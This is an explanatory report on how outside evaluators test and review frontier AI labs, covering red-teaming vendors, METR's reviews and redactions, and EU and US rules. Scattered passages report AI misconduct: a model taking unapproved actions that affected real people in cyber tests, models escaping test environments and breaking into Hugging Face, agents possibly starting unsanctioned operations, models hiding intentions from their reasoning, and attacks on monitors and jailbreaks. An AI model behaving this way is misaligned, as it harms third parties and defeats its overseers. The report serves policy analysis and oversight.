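Anthropic describes the organisations that attacked Fable's hacking safeguards, including Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, as "contracted external testers". The card does not give their fees, contract lengths or what they may publish. It does disclose that outside evaluations must now run with Anthropic's blocking filters on. This brings the tests closer to what customers experience, but it also produced the mixed score for Fable and Opus 4.8. The requirement seems to have exceptions, because biology experts generally worked with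 an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed.

The card gives access periods for some tests. METR had ten business days, and in one biology exercise, run with the Frontier Design Group, teams had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. The card doesn't give the start dates, which matter more when the periods are short, because a fault found the day before release is much harder to repair than one found a month earlier.

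More is public about a new kind of contract, in which a vendor's staff work inside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting company, would work there with access similar to an employee's. They will attack models, test safeguards and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

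Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when the company announced the funding, it admitted that pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would resemble one part of the arrangement that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it expects evaluators not to own shares in the laboratory they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture can meet the second condition more easily than a start-up with only a few laboratories as customers, because most of Accenture's income comes from elsewhere. But Accenture has also put $1 billion into evaluating AI laboratories, which gives it a strong reason to want laboratories to keep inviting it to evaluate them.

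### Standards for the reports

STREAM, the closest thing to a reporting standard, covers only tests on chemical and biological weapons. The 5.1 card is also most informative on that subject. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic gives the model's scores, 0.81 and 0.87, and the score it considers notable, 0.80. For a set of virology questions with images, it gives the model's score, 0.58, and the experts' average, 0.221. It also includes the scales that human experts used to rate the model's help, and explains that some scores come from an earlier version of the model because the finished one tended to refuse.

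Anthropic also reports conflicting and uncertain results. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it zero, meaning it added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. In a test of whether the model can design DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' safety checks, Anthropic acknowledges that its grading may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't. Knowing this would help a second team more than a more precise score would. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

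A laboratory can report a score well and still not explain the decision it based on that score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes biology results from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In one exercise, no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model stays below Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but asks what score would have crossed it. Another evaluator could get the same result and still not know whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from it.

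Outsiders have started to assess the cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are and does not test the models. A laboratory can do well in this kind of comparison by describing its tests clearly, even if the tests are bad. Clear descriptions make replication possible, but the comparison doesn't show whether a replication would succeed.

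No reporting standard exists yet for evaluators who work inside a laboratory. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the Accenture partnership, and added that there was also no standard for what information these evaluators should see.

### Are the reasons for short summaries good ones?

Anthropic gives two of the usual reasons for not publishing everything: some of the information is dangerous, and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company uses or how it trains its models. Instead, it shows more to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. For its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to let some outside reviewers read the passages it had removed and comment on whether the removals were appropriate. These reviewers could object to needless cuts, though the public still couldn't check the evidence.

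Both are good reasons to withhold a working attack, but they explain much less of what is missing from the table above. The number of people at Trajectory Labs, the number of tries Shade had and a grader's error rate would be of little use to a criminal or a competitor. If danger were the main reason for brevity, the biology section should be the shortest, but it includes thresholds, scoring scales and a dissenting expert. The document is so long that lack of space can't explain why the outside tests of Fable's hacking safeguards take up less than two pages.

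Vendors' trade secrets are a more plausible explanation, because a laboratory may have promised a vendor not to describe its methods. But a vendor can evidently reveal a good deal about a test without giving away what it sells. Gray Swan described its first contest on hidden instructions in detail, apart from the attacks, and laboratories kept buying its services.

The detailed reporting that followed AISI's accident is another reason to doubt that hacking tests can only be reported in a one-paragraph summary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 took unapproved actions that affected real people and organisations. It analyses one transcript in depth and then describes the other eight. The model had its hacking safeguards off and a live internet connection, so the material was at least as sensitive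 as a vendor's routine test. But AISI had already made the incident public, and it released its own report alongside Anthropic's. The terms of Trajectory Labs' contract are not public, and they may not have allowed it to do the same.

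## METR's reviews and the companies' right to redact

Unlike the firms that Anthropic hired to attack Fable's safeguards, METR takes no money from the laboratories it examines. It also discloses much more about the terms of its reviews and has seen far more of what goes on inside a laboratory. But laboratories still control much of what METR can publish. In November 2026, after eleven weeks of work on Anthropic's internal data, METR had to report its findings without most of the evidence it considered most informative.

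### Money, conflicts and redactions

Donors provide most of METR's income. METR names foundations, private individuals and AISI among its supporters, and also earns a little by advising the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026, not much less than the $80 million Irregular announced in 2025.

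METR accepts free use of the companies' models, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that laboratories charge customers for. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product the laboratories sell, so a large gift of them is worth a lot of money. METR needs to use the models to test them, but it also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering. That second use is a subsidy, which a laboratory could end. Gyges also alleges that $10 million of METR's funding came indirectly from a grant-maker whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone planned this.

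METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report. Gyges quotes one disclosure, that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a research centre that hosts some staff from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. Disclosure lets readers take the ties into account, although they have to guess how much weight to give them.

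Companies that share confidential information with METR can usually remove some of it before publication. Under the approach it published on 14 October 2026, METR may tell readers whether a company used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a statement answering both questions. The paragraphs on paid testers in Anthropic's system card include no such statement.

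### Three reviews of Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, such as planting security holes in code or quietly spoiling safety research. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, but had three significant and nine minor disagreements with the reasoning. These were down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

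METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions and published the questions but not the answers. One question was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning but still have them. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report, a correction that no reader of the finished report could have prompted.

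Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with the beliefs of employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched Anthropic's answers. METR also relied on Anthropic's private estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which it could not directly verify.

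METR also read both the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report and judged the redactions reasonable on the whole. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of some of the evidence it had shared privately, including the computing estimates.

A year later Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did a smaller job for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of a newer risk report. The third piece of work, the November assessment, had much wider access. The terms of the three differed considerably:

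| | October 2025 review | Review of 20 October 2026 | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | About ten weeks | "Relatively lightweight" | Eleven weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff |
| What METR saw | The full report, an internal review of it, sample data, answers from staff | The internal report | Internal data, including scores of unreleased models; about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | To review the text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
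| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the review of 20 October but didn't use it. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but didn't change its conclusions. This is mildly reassuring, though it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with a damaging review. If a company vetoes a review, the public may never learn that the review existed. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced closer access for evaluators, and they expect future work to have different terms.

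Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's, so that evaluators would know nearly as much about the company's systems as the company does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. The arrangement therefore informs METR more than it informs the public.

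### The November assessment

METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data.

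METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR, and not everyone on its team agreed on the central estimate. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, but the one-sentence summary published with the AP (2026) story leaves out that restriction.

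The same day, METR published a companion review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its public risk report, Anthropic had written that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but also called exceeding 2 "plausible". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

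The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. Only someone who had seen both versions could have made this comparison, and Anthropic let METR publish it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

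### What readers can conclude from evidence they can't see

Some of the evidence for the main estimate is public. METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. These numbers alone are consistent with either a slight or a large speedup at Anthropic.

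METR's conclusion of "around twice" is close to the published 1.9, so the hidden evidence evidently didn't change the central estimate much. It may have made METR more confident that the speed-up was real, or helped it separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as hiring. The two figures don't confirm each other, because METR used the published figure to reach its own.

Readers have only METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, and how much they should learn from it depends on how often METR is right. Suppose a reader thinks the true figure is equally likely to be about two or about 1.3. If METR would report "around twice" 80% of the time when the figure is two and 20% of the time when it's 1.3, the report raises the reader's confidence in two from 50% to 80%. If that 20% were 50% instead, the same report would raise it only to 62%.

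Nobody knows METR's real error rates, but its record gives some guidance. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR is therefore willing to criticise Anthropic in public. The November finding is weaker evidence of its independence, because a company preparing to sell shares may not mind investors hearing that its models are improving twice as fast.

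Without the notice about redactions, readers might mistake the published evidence for all of the evidence and think METR's conclusions poorly supported. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, which helps outsiders ask for what is missing. In the May review, by contrast, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

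Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This could be a safety reason, if faster AI research is dangerous, or a commercial one, since the redactions protect Anthropic's lead. Both motives would lead the company to remove much the same evidence, so readers can't tell from the redactions which mattered more. METR also wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain what to make of it.

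Liam Byrne, chair of a UK House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing, but didn't explain in the letter why the committee couldn't read the material in confidence.

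Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. When evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company gains less from choosing a friendly one. Cotra also wants laboratories to learn safety methods from one another's published evidence. That benefit is harder to get from a study of research speed, because the details outsiders need to check the study could also help a competitor speed up its own research.

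Readers could still draw some conclusions from the public part. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), written without access to the unredacted assessment, concluded from the published one that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed, so it did not fully concede Cotra's point.

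### Investigations of the summer's accidents

In August 2026, METR published a report on what its title calls a "brief" investigation of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI cooperated, but a second team could not rerun the analysis from the report. METR described its methods in an appendix but, as Cotra acknowledges, did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra maintains that a careful reader can still interpret the incident about as well as METR's own staff, and that may be true of the evidence in the report.

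METR was also preparing to investigate the incidents in which Anthropic's models got out of Irregular's test environments, but it doesn't appear to have published that investigation by 5 December 2026. METR's home page that day featured the OpenAI investigation and the November assessment, but nothing on Anthropic's incidents. Its list of updates didn't include such a report either, though the list is incomplete, since it leaves out the OpenAI investigation.

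### Staying on good terms

Early in 2026 METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their companies' knowledge. The companies provided their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that agents could plausibly have started small operations of this kind but could not have made them hard to shut down.

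For this project the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still redact facts about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it seemed highly relevant to the conclusions. The report therefore omits some interesting supporting details without a note. A company could also withdraw silently any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether other companies started alongside the four in the report and then withdrew.

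METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected these choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it resisted redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It also sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with its main findings. Dropping weak claims is normally good practice, but if an evaluator drops them only when they would annoy a company, its report will be too favourable even if every sentence in it is true. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour about these compromises is rare.

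Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

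Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be partly right, since an employee can break a rule on sensitive information during a conversation that the company has authorised. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the rule and the messages. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more careful. An employee worried about the rules may answer an evaluator's questions correctly but volunteer nothing else, and the evaluator might not notice.

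METR published more work on OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. The testing may have ended before the dismissals, so the report doesn't show whether the dismissals affected METR's access.

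### What non-profit status solves

Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the plants for their fees, METR doesn't depend on laboratories for fees, and it has no filters to sell. A laboratory can't reward it with a larger contract for a low attack success rate, and METR wouldn't directly lose any fees if a laboratory stopped cooperating. But donors who give because they worry about AI may be more impressed by alarming findings, which would push an evaluator in the opposite direction from a paying client.

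Going without fees may also keep evaluators' staffs small. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic, and argues that METR's staff could not even keep a record of what Anthropic does. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as their counterparts in established industries are. Fees would let the number of evaluators grow with the number of models, but would bring back the Gujarat problem if the laboratories chose whom to pay.

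Laboratories still choose which reviewers get access, whether or not they pay them. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR also has to convince laboratories that it can keep their secrets. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a laboratory that wanted to share less could cite the episode.

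Funding METR through donations doesn't make the evidence public. The terms of access gave Anthropic the right to redact the November assessment, and Anthropic would have had the same right if METR had charged a fee. Another evaluator could check the result only if Anthropic gave it the same records.

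## What governments ask of outside testers

No American law in force by December 2026 requires Anthropic to give another evaluator the records behind METR's assessment, or any laboratory to give a second red team the files behind a vendor's percentage result. The EU comes closest. Under its voluntary code, tests should be reproducible, but a developer can demonstrate this to officials in private.

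Most American rules and proposals call for an audit, which differs from a red-team test. An auditor checks whether a laboratory follows its own safety policy. Suppose the invented laboratory in the first section has a policy of hiring outside red-teamers and delaying any model with an attack success rate above 15%. An auditor could confirm that the laboratory hired the vendor and the vendor reported 12%, then sign off without anyone checking whether 12% was right.

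The last two rows of the table are proposals that Congress has not passed.

| | Must an outsider test the model? | Who may do it? | Who sees the results? | Must anyone be able to repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer signed, with exceptions | Independent, qualified evaluators; no licence | The EU's AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Yes, but the AI Office may be the only outsider with the files |
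| California and New York | No | Anyone the developer chooses | The public, after the developer's redactions | No |
| Illinois | No, but an outsider must audit compliance from 2028 | An independent, competent auditor; no licence | The public, for the developer's own safety reports | No |
| Federal hacking tests | No; developers may volunteer | The government | The government, in confidence | No public requirement |
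| White House Accord | No, but signatories promise to hire an auditor | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not explicitly, but an outsider must assess the developer's safety measures | A licensed organisation | The government; the public, after redactions | The government could order a repeat |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | Anyone who registers | The government, if a risk is imminent | Not reported |

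### The EU's code

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, and to document the results. Developers can do this themselves, but the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) calls for outside testers. Developers can sign the code as one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

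The Code's safety and security chapter calls for both independent evaluators and the developer's own staff to test a model. A developer can go without the independent evaluators if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. The same applies if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, which could happen often because there are so few specialists.

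The developer sends its full report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer includes outside evaluators' reports only as far as its confidentiality agreements allow, so a vendor's contract could keep the vendor's report from the AI Office. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

The Code treats reproducibility as part of a rigorous evaluation, which is more than any American state requires. A developer can show that a test is reproducible by having a third party repeat it, or by giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and methods in confidence. The second option can satisfy the Code while leaving everyone else unable to repeat the test, and a mistake would then be found only if the Office had the staff to look for it.

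The AI Office can also evaluate models itself. The Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, so the Commission could hire a red-teaming vendor. The Act set these enforcement powers to start on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

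### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. The report must disclose the extent to which outsiders took part in assessing those risks, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) illustrates how little the law requires with Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with a "barebones framework" that describes its practices only in general terms. Bullock, who works at the legal research group LawAI, thinks California was right to start with a light law but sees no realistic way to make xAI disclose as much as its competitors do.

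The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. It did not require developers to share those records, so third parties would still have needed permission to see them. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, which has no such record-keeping requirement. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write detailed rules, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise software companies in California as closely as a federal department could.

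In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three states' laws as a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate nationwide.

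Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes the Illinois law as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that the process works as intended. This requirement should catch a laboratory that promises outside tests and doesn't commission them, but it is much less likely to catch a faulty test. In spring 2026, an auditor of one of Irregular's customers could have confirmed that the laboratory had bought hacking tests from a well-known vendor and filed the results, without finding the open internet connection.

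The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No such standards exist for red-teaming, and Bullock points out that Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade group Chamber of Progress called its audit requirements "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The group's criticism about standards is fair, although auditors and laboratories have until 2028 to develop some.

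### Federal tests by invitation

No US federal law requires a laboratory to let outsiders test its models. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. Britain's AISI also relies on the laboratories' cooperation, so Anthropic was able to release Mythos 5.1 without giving it early access.

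President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept to this approach. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists the order's goals as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and protecting information systems from attack. The order called for a voluntary programme, headed by the National Security Agency, to test how well new models can hack. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the programme's framework in early August, by the order's deadline.

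According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), developers can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its public release, with a promise of confidentiality. That can be much longer than the 48 to 72 hours Irregular typically gets. Government testers also don't risk losing a fee if they report bad results. But the tests are secret, and so is part of the standard, because the framework includes a classified threshold. Even an outsider who got the same score as the government might not know how the government would treat it.

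Six companies signed the White House Accord at the end of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until the White House published them in December. By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

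The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably check. Each company writes its own standards, so two could both pass while meeting very different ones. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The published list also includes no qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish their findings. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the Accord binding, and a binding version would have to fill these gaps.

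### Governments as partners of the vendors

Government evaluators also work with the vendors. CAISI and AISI helped analyse Gray Swan's contest on hidden instructions, and both hold its full set of attacks. CAISI also plans to advise on the design of later contests.

The attacks are more useful to a government than the contest's published rates. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was much less likely. A government evaluator can therefore test a new model with the attacks that beat the most resistant ones, without holding another contest, at least until developers train their models to resist those attacks.

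However, if either body reran the attacks, the check would be less independent than one by a team that had no part in the original study. The partnership could also become awkward if CAISI gained power over the vendors. Under the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, CAISI would have licensed the organisations that audit laboratories, so Gray Swan might have had to apply to its research partner for a licence.

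### An emergency order over a jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, the US government told the company that it knew of a jailbreak for Fable 5 and used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, according to Reed (2026) in *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak*.

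It is unclear who found the jailbreak. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) cites reports that officials found ways around the safeguards, but Anthropic says the government had only become aware of one. The reason for the order is also in dispute. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). If so, the jailbreak was not the only reason for the order. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had seen did not justify such a sweeping order, and that the same standard, applied broadly, could "essentially halt" new frontier models.

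Anthropic's warning is plausible if the standard was that a model must have no jailbreaks. In Gray Swan's contest, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, so a government that withdrew every model with a known weakness would have withdrawn them all. A defensible order would need evidence of how often the jailbreak worked, how much skill it took and how much it added to an attacker's other tools. A second team with the jailbreak and access to the model could have measured all three. Without such a check, Bullock wrote, whether the decision was wise depended on "who you believe" about how serious the weakness was.

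There appears to be no public case in which a regulator has relied on, rejected or demanded a paid vendor's red-teaming report. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, opened inquiries into AI laboratories in 2026, but no vendor's report has become public through them. The commission could eventually examine one in such an inquiry, because a laboratory that quotes a vendor's figure in a system card is making a public claim about its product. In the nearest example from a legislature, the British committee asked for the redacted parts of an assessment by METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Anthropic refused.

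### Two bills in Congress

Bullock concluded from the Fable order that Congress should give the government a lawful and predictable way to act. The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

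The bill has two levels of outside scrutiny. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its safety framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would judge whether the framework and the safety measures are good enough and whether the company follows them.

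To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, listing its benchmarks, methods, staff qualifications and subcontractors. It would then have a right of access to unredacted records and to the developer's staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the text before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have another seven days to judge whether the fixes were adequate.

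The verifier would have to report any significant limit on its access. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy. The developer would have to describe and justify each type of redaction, and if the under secretary or an attorney general thought one too broad, the under secretary could read the original and rule on it. By contrast, METR's agreement for the November assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information without having to justify it to anyone. But under the bill, freedom-of-information requests would not cover the documents the government receives, so researchers and journalists could not use them to obtain the redacted material.

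The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", and verifiers and developers would have to keep the unredacted reports and supporting materials for at least five years. This would be the first American law to let an official order a second safety assessment just to check whether the first was right.

The power might still not cover the vendors' tests. A specialist subcontracted by the verifier would have the same duties as the verifier, but a vendor that the laboratory hired earlier would not. If Gray Swan or Irregular tested a model for the laboratory and kept its attacks or grading rules to itself, the verifier could demand only what the laboratory had. The second assessment might then repeat the verifier's reading of the vendor's report but not the vendor's test.

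Another clause could affect how laboratories quote vendors. In the report that accompanies a new model, a developer would be forbidden to knowingly "convey a false impression" about its risk assessments or their results, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. This is stricter than a ban on false statements. If the hypothetical 12% came from a test of catastrophic risks, a developer might break the rule by printing it without saying that the vendor tested a more heavily protected model than customers would use, even though the number is true. A developer that acted reasonably and in good faith would have a defence.

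The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The under secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law.

The rival proposal is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, an AI laboratory, had been showing to members of Congress. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a laboratory and its models. The laboratory could pay them as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the gravest kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

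Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would not need licences. They would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Both this draft and the FRONTIER Act address risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model by emergency order, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators. An evaluator's alarming report could therefore lead to a case, but the department would have to prove the danger separately.

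Hashim suggests that Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the government singled it out. That would explain the role for the courts better than it explains the absence of standards for evaluators. Anthropic told reporters that the draft followed a policy framework it had been promoting since June. According to Quartz (2026), the company used that framework to call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposals. After the draft leaked, safety advocates objected, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the language on overriding state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape control better than its rival's.

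Both bills would override the three states' laws on frontier AI. If either passed soon, the Illinois audits might never begin.

### Should testers need a licence?

The main argument for licensing, made by Bullock, is that when the laboratory pays and anyone may do the job, auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble, and that only the distant prospect of a lawsuit discourages a laboratory from hiring an auditor that approves everything. Neither Anthropic's ban on payment for a particular result nor the same ban in the FRONTIER Act's rules for yearly audits would prevent this, because the laboratory could still hire a different auditor next time.

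Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of being lenient enough to approve an unsafe laboratory, and the laboratory can find out which ones are lenient. If it can choose from 20 registered evaluators, the chance that at least one will approve it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With three licensed evaluators, the chance is 27%, even if licensing doesn't make them stricter. If someone else picked the evaluator at random, the chance would be 10% however many there were.

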